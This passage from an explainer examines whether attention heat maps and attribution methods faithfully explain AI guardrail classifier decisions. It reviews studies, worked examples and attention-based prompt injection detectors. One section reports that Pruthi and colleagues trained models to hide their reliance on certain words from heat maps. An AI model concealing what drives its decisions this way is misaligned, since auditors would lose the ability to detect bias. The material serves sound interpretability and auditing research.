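The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical weights and ln 2, or about 0.69, for weights that do not overlap. The two columns of weights in the table above are 0.05 apart, while (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0.9, 0.1) are 0.62 apart. Jain and Wallace often got close to the maximum. For the review with "waste", they found weights that made "was" the prominent word and left the output at 0.01.

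The main exception was diabetes. When the model had recognised the disease, moving the attention usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary revealed the diagnosis. A guardrail that flags a prompt because of one rare chemical name might behave the same way, and its heat map would then be more trustworthy than usual. But to rely on it, the auditor would already need to know that the decision depended on one word.

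### Erasing the darkest items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some of the attention weights to zero, scaled up the rest so that they summed to 1 again, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes.

In the worked example, erasing token 1 from the first set of weights leaves (0.75, 0.25) on the other two tokens and a logit of 1.25, so the system still flags the prompt at a threshold of 0.5. The decision flips only when token 2 is also erased. Serrano and Smith found the same pattern on a large scale, in models whose last attention layer weights whole sentences. They compared erasing the sentence with the highest weight and erasing a random one. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the decision. This effect is surprisingly weak,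 given that the texts typically had ten or fewer sentences. Redundancy is probably part of the reason, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

To allow for redundancy, Serrano and Smith erased items one by one, from the highest weight down, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by attention often needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by gradients often needed fewer still. In all 16 models they tested that mix information between neighbouring words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In recurrent models that weight individual words, they often had to erase a large share of the text before the decision flipped, and an explanation that consists of hundreds of words is of little use even if it is faithful.

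Attention did much better in models that did not mix information between words. The decision flipped after far fewer erasures, and attention ranked words about as well as gradients or better. This fits what Jain and Wallace suspected about their own results. It is also a reason to doubt heat maps of guardrail decisions, because a transformer's attention layers are designed to mix information between words.

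### Does a second explanation refute the first?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) answered Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with gradients convincing, but not the argument based on shuffled weights and weights found by search. They first object that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by "explanation". If people want only a plausible account, a second account doesn't make the first one false or useless. In the worked example, someone who names token 1 has picked out a word that did raise the score.

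Their second objection is that Jain and Wallace never showed that any model would produce the new weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others, but Jain and Wallace picked new weights separately for each text. It is not surprising that they could do this without changing the model's output, since the output is a single number and an average IMDB review has 179 words whose weights they could adjust.

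Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first is to fix all attention weights at the same value and retrain the model. If it performs just as well, the learned weights contributed nothing that needs explaining. The F1 score hardly changed on two news datasets (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other), and they dropped both from the later tests. On the diabetes dataset it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The second test is to train the same model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies without tampering. It already varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the extreme weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

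In the third test, they took the attention weights from a trained recurrent model and imposed them on a simple model that sees each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help. The fourth is a fairer version of the search for alternatives: they trained a complete second model, an "adversary", to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention far from the first one's. They then used the adversary's weights as a guide for the simple model too. These are the simple model's F1 scores:

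| Task | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Weights from the ordinary recurrent model | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights helped the simple model on every task, and they helped more than the weights it learned for itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on every task except anemia, and on film reviews they were worse than no guidance. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights from ordinary training contain real information about which words matter.

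That is good evidence that attention tends to land on informative words, but an auditor needs to know which words a particular decision relied on. On the long film reviews, the adversary whose weights were such a poor guide had an F1 of 0.905 itself, as good as the ordinary model's. Its attention had moved away from the useful words without making its decisions less accurate. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that adversaries like this should worry anyone who hopes to find the one faithful explanation in attention. They also found that a real model can't move its attention as far as Jain and Wallace's searches suggested without changing its predictions more.

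Attention weights can help detect an attack even if they don't explain the model's behaviour. Some detectors of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model will process, use attention only as a signal. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) builds on one called Attention Tracker, which checks whether attention has shifted from the user's task to the injected text. Users can evaluate Attention Tracker by counting its errors, as with any other classifier, without assuming that attention caused the model's behaviour.

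### Hiding a word from the heat map

A defender of attention could still say that an adversary is a different model, which may really work differently. Pruthi and colleagues closed this gap with tasks on which a classifier does well only if it uses certain words. In one, the label was the gender of the person in a biography, and they had assigned it from the pronouns alone. They then trained classifiers with a penalty for attention on those words:

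$$R=-\lambda\ln(1-A)$$

$A$ is the total attention on the listed words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 1, the penalty is 0.92 when the words get 60% of the attention and 0.01 when they get 1%. The table gives results for λ = 0.1, including some for BERT, a transformer encoder:

| Task and model | Accuracy with the words removed | Ordinary training: accuracy, attention on the words | With the penalty: accuracy, attention on the words |
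|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon, recurrent | 93.3% | 96.4%, 50.3% | 96.4%, 0.08% |
| Gender, recurrent | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, under 0.000001% |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| Sentiment, recurrent | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 60.6%, 0.04% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.9%, under 0.01% |

Only the recurrent sentiment model lost much accuracy. The others kept using words that barely showed up in their heat maps. Pruthi and colleagues found two ways this happens. A recurrent network can pass the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. Their gender classifier still got over 99% of cases right when they set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero. A model that can't pass information this way can make those words' vectors longer. A weight of 0.01 on a token with a contribution of 200 adds as much to the logit as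 0.5 on a token with a contribution of 4.

In the BERT experiments, Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between the listed words and the rest of the text so that information from the listed words could not reach other words. An ordinary transformer has no such barrier, so hiding its use of a word should be even easier.

They also showed three graduate students the heat maps from the occupation classifiers and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the penalised model, although both models used gender. They still rated the misleading maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, against 3.00 for the ordinary ones. The students agreed with each other almost perfectly, but three people are too few for the percentages to mean much.

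This is the most important result of the dispute for an auditor. Suppose a guardrail flags harmless questions because they name a particular religion, and the company trained it with such a penalty. An auditor who receives only heat maps will see nothing wrong, but one who can change the name of the religion and score the question again will notice the bias at once.

### Why use attention at all?

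Bastings and Filippova questioned why researchers were still defending attention as an explanation. In most of the papers, the goal was to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, apparently to help developers, who need a faithful answer more than a plausible one. Input attribution methods are designed for this purpose, and a later section covers how they work and how well. They typically follow the whole computation from the words to the output, while an attention weight describes one point in the middle of it. Attention weights are slightly faster to get, but many attribution methods need only one extra backward pass through the network. It is also odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients when one could use the gradients themselves.

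Bastings and Filippova don't claim that attribution is reliable. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's score may change for that reason alone. A list of word scores also captures little of a complicated calculation. They allow that attention may be useful for other purposes, such as helping people do a task faster.

Later work has mostly supported the view that attention weights don't reliably explain a model's decision. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives the explanations that attention, gradients and a deletion-based method give for the same attention-based model, and concludes that attention weights can mislead. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compares attribution methods on transformer text classifiers by removing the top-ranked words and measuring how far the prediction falls. In one of its comparisons on IMDB reviews,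 raw attention scored 0.27, the best older method 0.52 and the paper's own method 0.74. The new method's inventors had a stake in its score, but not in the gap between raw attention and the best older method.

Text classification may also be an unusually hard case for explanations based on attention. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues, who found that random attention weights barely hurt text classifiers, whereas uniform weights make translation models much worse. Guardrails are text classifiers, so good results for attention in translation give auditors little reason to trust it in guardrails.

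At least one recent guardrail has a last step much like that of the 2019 models. The classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses attention to combine its token vectors into one and passes the result to a linear layer, so the arithmetic of the three-token example applies directly. The guardrail explains its decisions with a separate classifier, trained to label each token safe or unsafe, rather than with the attention weights.

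### Do heat maps help people?

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) tested whether heat maps help people know when to distrust a classifier, which could make even an unfaithful heat map useful to a reviewer. All 180 participants saw predictions from a classifier that identifies birds in photographs, and some also saw one of eight kinds of explanation, five of which were heat maps. Participants then had to predict which images the classifier would get right. Those who saw heat maps did no better than those who saw no explanation. Some of the other explanations did help, such as showing what change to the image would have changed the classifier's answer.

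Despite the paper's title, the five heat maps came from attribution methods for images, not from attention weights over text. Some of these methods belong to the same families that Bastings and Filippova recommend. The study is therefore evidence against heat maps in general, but it did not test whether attention weights produce worse ones.

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) studied a situation closer to a guardrail reviewer's. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research abstracts by type of study, with help from a transformer classifier. They saw its prediction and the probability it assigned, and in most conditions shading behind the words or bars under them showed the attention weights. The experts rated the helpfulness of this highlighting between about 1.6 and 2.6 out of 5, depending on the type of study and how the weights were displayed.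 Shading usually scored higher than bars, even though both showed the same kind of weights. The predicted probability scored above 4 out of 5 in every condition.

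## What do attention weights show in a transformer with many layers?

A transformer guardrail classifier produces a separate attention heat map for each head in each layer. The encoder BERT-base, for example, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. On a text of 122 tokens, each head computes 122 × 122 weights, for a total of over two million. Anyone who wants one number per word has to pick a few of these weights or combine them, and both are harder than in the mostly single-layer models of the 2019 dispute.

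### Positions are no longer words

In the first layer, an attention weight on the position of "rules" is a weight on the word "rules". From the second layer on, the vector at that position also contains information from other words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset through BERT and used gradients to estimate what share of each position's vector came from each input token. The median share from the position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

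The original word was still the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions in the last two layers, and a simple linear map could recover the right token from 93% of last-layer vectors. So the word under a heat map's darkest cell is usually a reasonable label for that position. But a last-layer weight of 0.5 on "rules" is mostly a weight on information from the rest of the text.

Attention weights also leave out two parts of each layer. The residual connection adds the attention output to the vector already there. If that vector is ten times as long as the attention output, the weights describe only how the model computed a small change. The feed-forward network doesn't move information between positions, but it can amplify or suppress what attention brought in.

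### Large weights on short vectors

Even within one head, the weight is only half of the calculation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix. Pruthi and colleagues had found that a word with a tiny weight can still matter if its vector is long. Conversely, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length only 0.09. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore propose measuring the length $\lVert\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$ instead of $\alpha_{ij}$.

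In a test on 992 Wikipedia passages, BERT put very large weights on punctuation and on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors these tokens contributed were generally short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the large weights and short vectors largely cancelled out. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06. Rare words tended to have longer vectors than common ones but nearly the same weights. If guardrails behave the same way, a rare chemical name could matter more to a decision than its attention weight suggests.

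The norm is a better measure of what a head moves, but it doesn't show the vector's direction. A vector with a large norm might raise the harm score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### Attention sinks

In language models, most heads put their largest weight on a token that contains no information about the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey from 2026, defines an attention sink as a token that gets very high attention despite its low information content. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. Because of the mask on later tokens, the vector at the first position can't depend on anything that follows, so it contains no information about the user's words.

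Softmax makes this behaviour useful. The weights in a row have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing to add must still put its weight somewhere. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. If we treat its value as zero, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) does, the head's output becomes

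$$\sum_{j\ge 0}A_j v_j\;\approx\;(1-A_0)\sum_{j\ge 1}\frac{A_j}{1-A_0}\,v_j$$

The more weight $A_0$ a head puts on the sink, the less it contributes. At $A_0 = 0.95$, it contributes a twentieth of what it would with no weight on the sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models learn to use the sink this way to keep tokens from mixing too much. Consistent with this, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in deeper layers, removing heads with more attention on the first token had less effect.

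A common fix is to drop the first token from the heat map and rescale the rest, but this hides how active each head is. A head with 95% of its weight on the sink then looks as active as one with 5% there. *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in one head of the last layer of Llama 3 8B and a weak one in a head of the first layer.

There is some dispute about whether sinks are empty. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that take several kinds of input and found that short sink vectors can still have meaningful structure. These vectors add roughly the same shift to the output at every position, and suppressing attention to the sinks did not improve performance. But an auditor can't use a shift shared by all positions to identify which word caused a flag.

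### Different weights, same output

In the 2019 experiments, different attention weights could produce the same final score. Brunner and colleagues proved the stronger result that different weights in a transformer head can produce exactly the same output vector, so everything the model computes afterwards is also the same.

Suppose three tokens have the values (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both give the output (1, 1), because the third value lies halfway between the other two. In a long text, there are always other weights that give the same output. If the text has $n$ tokens and each value vector has $d_v$ entries, the $n$ weights must satisfy $d_v$ equations to give that output and one more to sum to 1. That leaves at least $n-d_v-1$ independent directions in which the weights can change. BERT has $d_v=64$, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least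 447. Softmax weights are always above zero, so small enough steps in these directions keep every weight positive.

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect. If the rows of $T$ are the tokens' value vectors after the output matrix, and $LN(T)$ is the set of weight changes that $T$ turns into zero, the "effective attention" is

$$A^{\perp}=A-\mathrm{Projection}_{LN(T)}\,A$$

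In BERT, using effective attention removed the peak of attention on separator tokens in the middle layers. Effective attention weights can be negative, so they can't be read as shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights positive and summing to 1.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how a model generates its weights. The model computes them from queries and keys, and the size of the keys limits which weights are possible. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar complaint about weights found by search. This is a fair objection to the claim that the model could just as well have used other weights, but part of what the heat map displays may still have had no effect on the output. The proof also doesn't cover texts of 64 tokens or fewer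 in BERT, and many prompts are that short.

### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back through the layers to the input words. Their first method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer and mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=0.5\,A^{(\ell)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

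This example uses invented numbers and an encoder with two layers and three tokens: a classification token and the words "ignore" and "rules". The classification head receives only the classification token's final vector, so only that token's row of attention weights matters in the second layer.

| Row | Attention to (classification, ignore, rules) | After mixing in the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, classification | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) |
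| Layer 1, ignore | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.05, 0.55, 0.40) |
| Layer 1, rules | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) |
| Layer 2, classification | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |

Rollout weights the three first-layer rows by the last row of the table:

$$0.6\,(0.60,0.10,0.30)+0.3\,(0.05,0.55,0.40)+0.1\,(0.05,0.05,0.90)=(0.38,\;0.23,\;0.39)$$

In the last layer, the raw attention weight is 0.6 on "ignore" and 0.2 on "rules". Rollout ranks "rules" higher, with 0.39 against 0.23 for "ignore", because the other two positions had attended heavily to "rules" one layer earlier.

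The second method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from the classification token down to each word. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. The three paths to "rules" carry 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 0.7, and the total for "ignore" is 0.45. Attention flow is slow to compute because the computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so a text four times as long takes 256 times as much.

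To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They compared the attention scores with the effect of blanking out each word and with gradients. They also tried DistilBERT, a small encoder, on sentiment classification. These are the average rank correlations for the last layer:

| Task and comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
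|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, blanking out words | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Most of rollout's large gain in the first row was available without any tracing, since raw attention in the first layer had a correlation of 0.69 on the same test. The sentiment classifier is the closest of these to a guardrail, and all three methods were nearly useless on it by this measure.

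Rollout also rests on crude assumptions. It gives the residual connection exactly half the weight in every layer and ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method, but interprets it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the model's vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout is the same whichever class the model favours, so the maps for "harmful" and "harmless" are identical.

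### Weighting attention by gradients

Gradients can supply the missing connection to the decision. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, score token $i$ in one layer as

$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \frac{\partial z}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here $z$ is the logit to be explained, $o_c$ is entry $c$ of the attention output, $v_{ic}$ is the same entry of the token's value vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weight $\lambda_i$ is a softened version of the attention weight. The method then adds up the scores over several layers.

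Suppose the logit for "unsafe" has gradients of (1, −2). A token with weight 0.7 and value (1, 1) gets 0.7 × (1 − 2) = −0.7, which ReLU turns into 0. A second token with weight 0.2 and value (3, 1) gets 0.2 × (3 − 2) = 0.2. The first token would be darkest on an attention map, but to a first approximation it lowered the logit. Because of the ReLU, the final map can't show that this token counted against blocking.

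Huang and Chan tested the method on a Llama and a Mistral model with five datasets. When they removed words at random, with each word's chance of removal proportional to its score, the output changed more with their method than with raw attention. The averages were 0.919 against 0.768 for one model and 0.520 against 0.507 for the other. The first model's larger gap comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without BoolQ, raw attention is slightly ahead, at 0.567 to 0.550. Raw attention also did slightly better on both models when they kept the high-scoring words instead of removing them. The formula fixes an obvious fault, but these results give an auditor little reason to expect much better explanations from it.

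### Reading attention in a guardrail

In an encoder such as Prompt Guard 2, the natural row to inspect is the one for the position that feeds the classification head. Part of its attention stays on special tokens, which are not the user's words. In the worked example, 0.38 of the rollout remained on the classification token itself.

Attention weights are harder to interpret when a guardrail generates its verdict as text. The relevant weights are those from the position that produces "safe" or "unsafe", where attention is divided among the user's message, the policy, the template and the attention sink. Suppose the policy and template take up 800 tokens and the message takes up 20. If the first token, which is the sink, gets 70% of the attention and the rest is spread evenly, the whole message gets 0.7%. A heat map that rescaled the message's weights to fill the color range would make that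 small share look important.

A small attention weight on the user's message also doesn't mean that the message had little influence. Llama Guard's prompt template puts the closing instruction after the conversation, so the model's representations of that instruction can already contain information about what the user asked. *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) provides evidence that chat models use template tokens this way. Small classifiers applied to the outputs of attention heads made predictions that, on malicious prompts, converged at the last template tokens before the answer. A heat map would show attention to those tokens as attention to the template, even if they carried information about the message.

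Rollout is a poor remedy here because the mask on later tokens biases it towards early ones. With three tokens and two layers in which every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, rollout from the last position gives (0.32, 0.24, 0.44). The first token gets about a third more than the second, though no head is biased towards it. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias and recommend correcting for it. In a guardrail, the bias would favour the opening of the template. *AtMan* (2023) tested an adapted rollout on this kind of model. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout's average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method.

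Users of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard write their own policy for the model and, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, can also set how much it reasons. When it reasons before its verdict, the verdict position can draw on that reasoning as well as on the original message, so its attention is spread over more text.

In *Track 3*, NaoyaTakashima explains that Elith, a Japanese company, submitted a research interface for observing the 20-billion-parameter version token by token. This kind of access reveals internal behaviour that a verdict alone doesn't, but it doesn't validate attention as an explanation. That would require changing the words that the display marks as important and checking whether the verdict changes.

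### Attention as a detection signal

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt injection detector that, like Attention Tracker, uses attention only as a signal. It distinguishes instructions that conflict with the model's task, instructions that support the task, and texts with no relevant instruction. If a grammar tool returns "use active voice for clarity" to a writing assistant, that text belongs in the second group, but many older detectors would flag it.

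The detector collects the attention weights from every token of the suspicious text to every token of the higher-priority instruction, in all layers and heads. The simpler version averages these weights over all token pairs, leaving one number per head, and a small neural network classifies the result. A second version processes each token pair before averaging.

Both versions missed at most 1% of attacks in the user's own prompt in each of eight subject areas. Attention Tracker, the older detector that averages attention from a few selected heads and applies a threshold, missed between 49% and 95%. Jia and colleagues had built this benchmark with GPT-4o and trained their detector on examples from it. On the rule-following part of IHEval, an outside benchmark, the simpler version missed 14% of conflicting instructions and wrongly flagged 8% of acceptable ones when it used attention from Qwen3-8B.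 The second version missed 4% and wrongly flagged 3%.

These results show that attention patterns differ between attacks and ordinary instructions, but not which words caused the difference. The simpler version could not identify them, because it averages over the words before classifying.

AISA, a related method, uses the outputs of attention heads, which also depend on the value vectors, instead of the attention weights. Song and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each head's output at the last token of the prompt, kept the 16 heads that did best on validation data, and averaged their scores. With Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an average accuracy of 91.9% on 13 datasets, compared with 92.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On AEGIS-2, which was not in the training data, AISA got 72% right and GPT-5-mini got 80%.

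In an early experiment, Song and colleagues compared 15 places to attach a classifier in each layer. Averaging the outputs of every head gave the lowest accuracy of the 15, while using only the best heads gave the highest. Rollout first averages all the heads in a layer, so it could lose the most informative ones in the same way.

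## How else can a decision be traced to particular words?

The simplest way to find out whether a word affected a decision is to change the word and score the text again. Attribution methods build on this idea and give every word a number for its contribution to the score. But each method defines "contribution" differently, so two methods can disagree about a classifier even when its exact behavior is known.

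Suppose a developer asks how to "kill a process", which means to stop a running program. A guardrail classifier gives these invented scores, depending on which of the two main words are present:

| Words present | Unsafe score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| "kill" alone | 0.80 |
| "process" alone | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.30 |

The word "process" has no effect on its own, but next to "kill" it lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.30. If the threshold is 0.25, the system still blocks the question, and the developer wants to know why.

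### Removing one word at a time

Occlusion, also called leave-one-out or feature ablation, removes a word and records how far the score falls:

$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Without "kill", the score falls from 0.30 to 0.05, so "kill" gets +0.25. Without "process", it rises to 0.80, so "process" gets −0.50.

Occlusion can miss redundant words. If a request has two dangerous words and scores 0.95 with either or both of them, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion gives both words 0. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives a medical example in which either of two warning signs in a patient's notes would justify immediate treatment.

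The auditor also has to choose how to remove a word. Deleting it leaves a natural sequence of words but shifts the position of every word after it. Replacing it with a mask symbol keeps the positions, but Delaunay points out that this symbol was absent from the pretraining of decoder models (language models that generate text from left to right, such as Llama Guard).

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids the choice by averaging the score over every token that could have stood in the word's place, weighted by how likely the model finds each token there. Suppose the model gives "start" a probability of 0.6, "stop" 0.3 and "kill" 0.1 in "… a process", and that "start" and "stop" each produce a score of 0.05, while "kill" produces 0.30. The average score is then 0.075. The attribution of "kill" is the logarithm of its score divided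 by this average, ln(0.30/0.075) ≈ 1.39. The exact average has one term for every token in the vocabulary, so it takes far more computation than deleting the word.

An auditor without access to the model's weights or scores can still test which words matter by replacing them. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace each word with its nearest neighbours in meaning, collect several answers to the old and new prompts, and test whether the answers differ by more than chance. In one of their examples, a model's legal advice is sensitive to the name of the person involved, which should be irrelevant.

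### Sharing out the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are words and the payoff is the difference between the score of the full text and the score with no words. A word's value is the change in score when it joins the text, averaged over every order in which the words could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

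$N$ is the set of all $M$ words, and $S$ is a set of words already present. Adding "kill" first raises the score by 0.75, and adding it second raises it by 0.25, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.50. Adding "process" first changes nothing, and adding it second lowers the score by 0.50, so its Shapley value is −0.25. The two values sum to 0.25, the difference between the score with both words (0.30) and the score with neither (0.05). The occlusion values sum to −0.25, which does not match that difference.

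Both calculations are correct. Occlusion shows what would happen if the developer removed one word from this question, which is useful for rewording it. Shapley values divide the rise from 0.05 to 0.30 among the words, which is more useful for finding what pushed the score over the threshold. They also handle redundancy better. In the request with two dangerous words, if the score is 0.05 with neither, each word gets 0.45.

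An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of words. For 20 words, that is 1,048,576 texts. The usual shortcut is KernelSHAP, one of a family of methods called SHAP, which estimates the values from a sample. Delaunay used at most 512 subsets per text. (SHAP can also score a model's internal features, where *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found correlations of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the features' measured importance; a later section covers such features.)

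### Fitting a simpler model

LIME removes random sets of words, scores the resulting texts, and fits a linear equation to the scores, with one coefficient per word. Texts closer to the original count for more. With $z_i=1$ if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{n}\pi(z^{(n)})\Big(f(z^{(n)})-\phi_0-\sum_i\phi_i z_i^{(n)}\Big)^2$$

usually with a small penalty on large coefficients. The weight $\pi$ defines the neighbourhood, and the auditor has to choose it. Without the penalty, giving all four versions of "kill a process" equal weight produces +0.50 and −0.25, the Shapley values. Ignoring the version with neither word produces +0.25 and −0.50, the occlusion values. Weights of 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each one-word text and 0.1 for the text with neither give +0.35 and −0.40.

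With that last set of weights, the fitted equation predicts 0.38 for the text with neither word, but the classifier's score is 0.05. No linear equation can match all four scores, because the effect of "process" depends on whether "kill" is present. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) therefore recommends checking how closely the fitted model mimics the original near the text in question. LIME and KernelSHAP also sample randomly, so two runs of either method can give different explanations of the same decision. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) averages the results of both methods over three random seeds.

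KernelSHAP fits the same kind of equation with different weights:

$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

Here $|z|$ is the number of words present. In a 20-word prompt, a text with one word missing gets a weight of 0.05, nearly 50,000 times the weight of a text with half its words missing. The formula gives infinite weight to the full and empty texts, which forces the equation to match both exactly.

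### Following the gradient

Anyone with the model's weights can use gradients instead of removing words. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of a word's input vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that entry, then adds up the products:

$$\phi_i=\sum_c x_{ic}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ic}}$$

*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) used this method to compare how much the language model Qwen2.5-7B relied on background sentences and on the question itself when judging safety.

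A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. It can be close to zero even where a larger change would move the output a lot, as Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. For example, at a logit of 6, a classifier's score is 0.998 and the gradient of the score with respect to the logit is 0.0025, so the words that produced the score appear to have almost no influence.

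Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a text made of zero vectors, to the real text:

$$\phi_i=\sum_c(x_{ic}-x'_{ic})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{ic}}\,d\alpha$$

Gradient methods require scores for texts in which words are only partly present, so the worked example needs an extra assumption. Let $k$ and $p$ run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present). The simplest smooth function that fits the four scores is $0.05+0.75k-0.50kp$. At the full text, gradient times input gives +0.25 for $k$ and −0.50 for $p$, the same as occlusion. Integrated gradients from an empty baseline give +0.50 and −0.25, the same as Shapley values. These matches are exact because the function is so simple, but in a real network they are approximate at best.

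Pramanik and colleagues also criticise integrated gradients for depending heavily on the baseline. The attributions must sum to the difference between the real score and the baseline's score. If the classifier gave a text of zero vectors a score of 0.40, the attributions for "kill" and "process" would have to sum to −0.10, as if the two words had made the question safer.

| Method | "kill" | "process" | Model runs for 20 words | Choice left open |
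|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.25 | −0.50 | 21 | What replaces a missing word |
| Exact Shapley values | +0.50 | −0.25 | 1,048,576 | What replaces missing words |
| KernelSHAP | +0.50 | −0.25 | 512 in Delaunay's audit | What replaces missing words, and how many subsets to sample |
| LIME, with the example's weights | +0.35 | −0.40 | As many as the auditor samples | Which texts count as close |
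| Gradient times input | +0.25 | −0.50 | 1, with a backward pass | None openly, but it implies a baseline of zero vectors |
| Integrated gradients | +0.50 | −0.25 | 16 in Huang and Chan's tests, each with a backward pass | The baseline |

All of these methods can explain the logit instead of the score, which matters when the score is near 0 or 1. In one of Delaunay's examples, removing one of two redundant symptoms lowers the logit by more than a third, from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the score only from 0.989 to 0.943. An attribution based on the score would barely reflect this loss of evidence.

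### How researchers test faithfulness

Most tests of faithfulness change the words that an attribution ranks highest and measure what happens to the score. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the top $k$ words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are left:

$$\mathrm{Comp}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus \text{top }k}),\qquad \mathrm{Suff}=f(x)-f(x_{\text{top }k})$$

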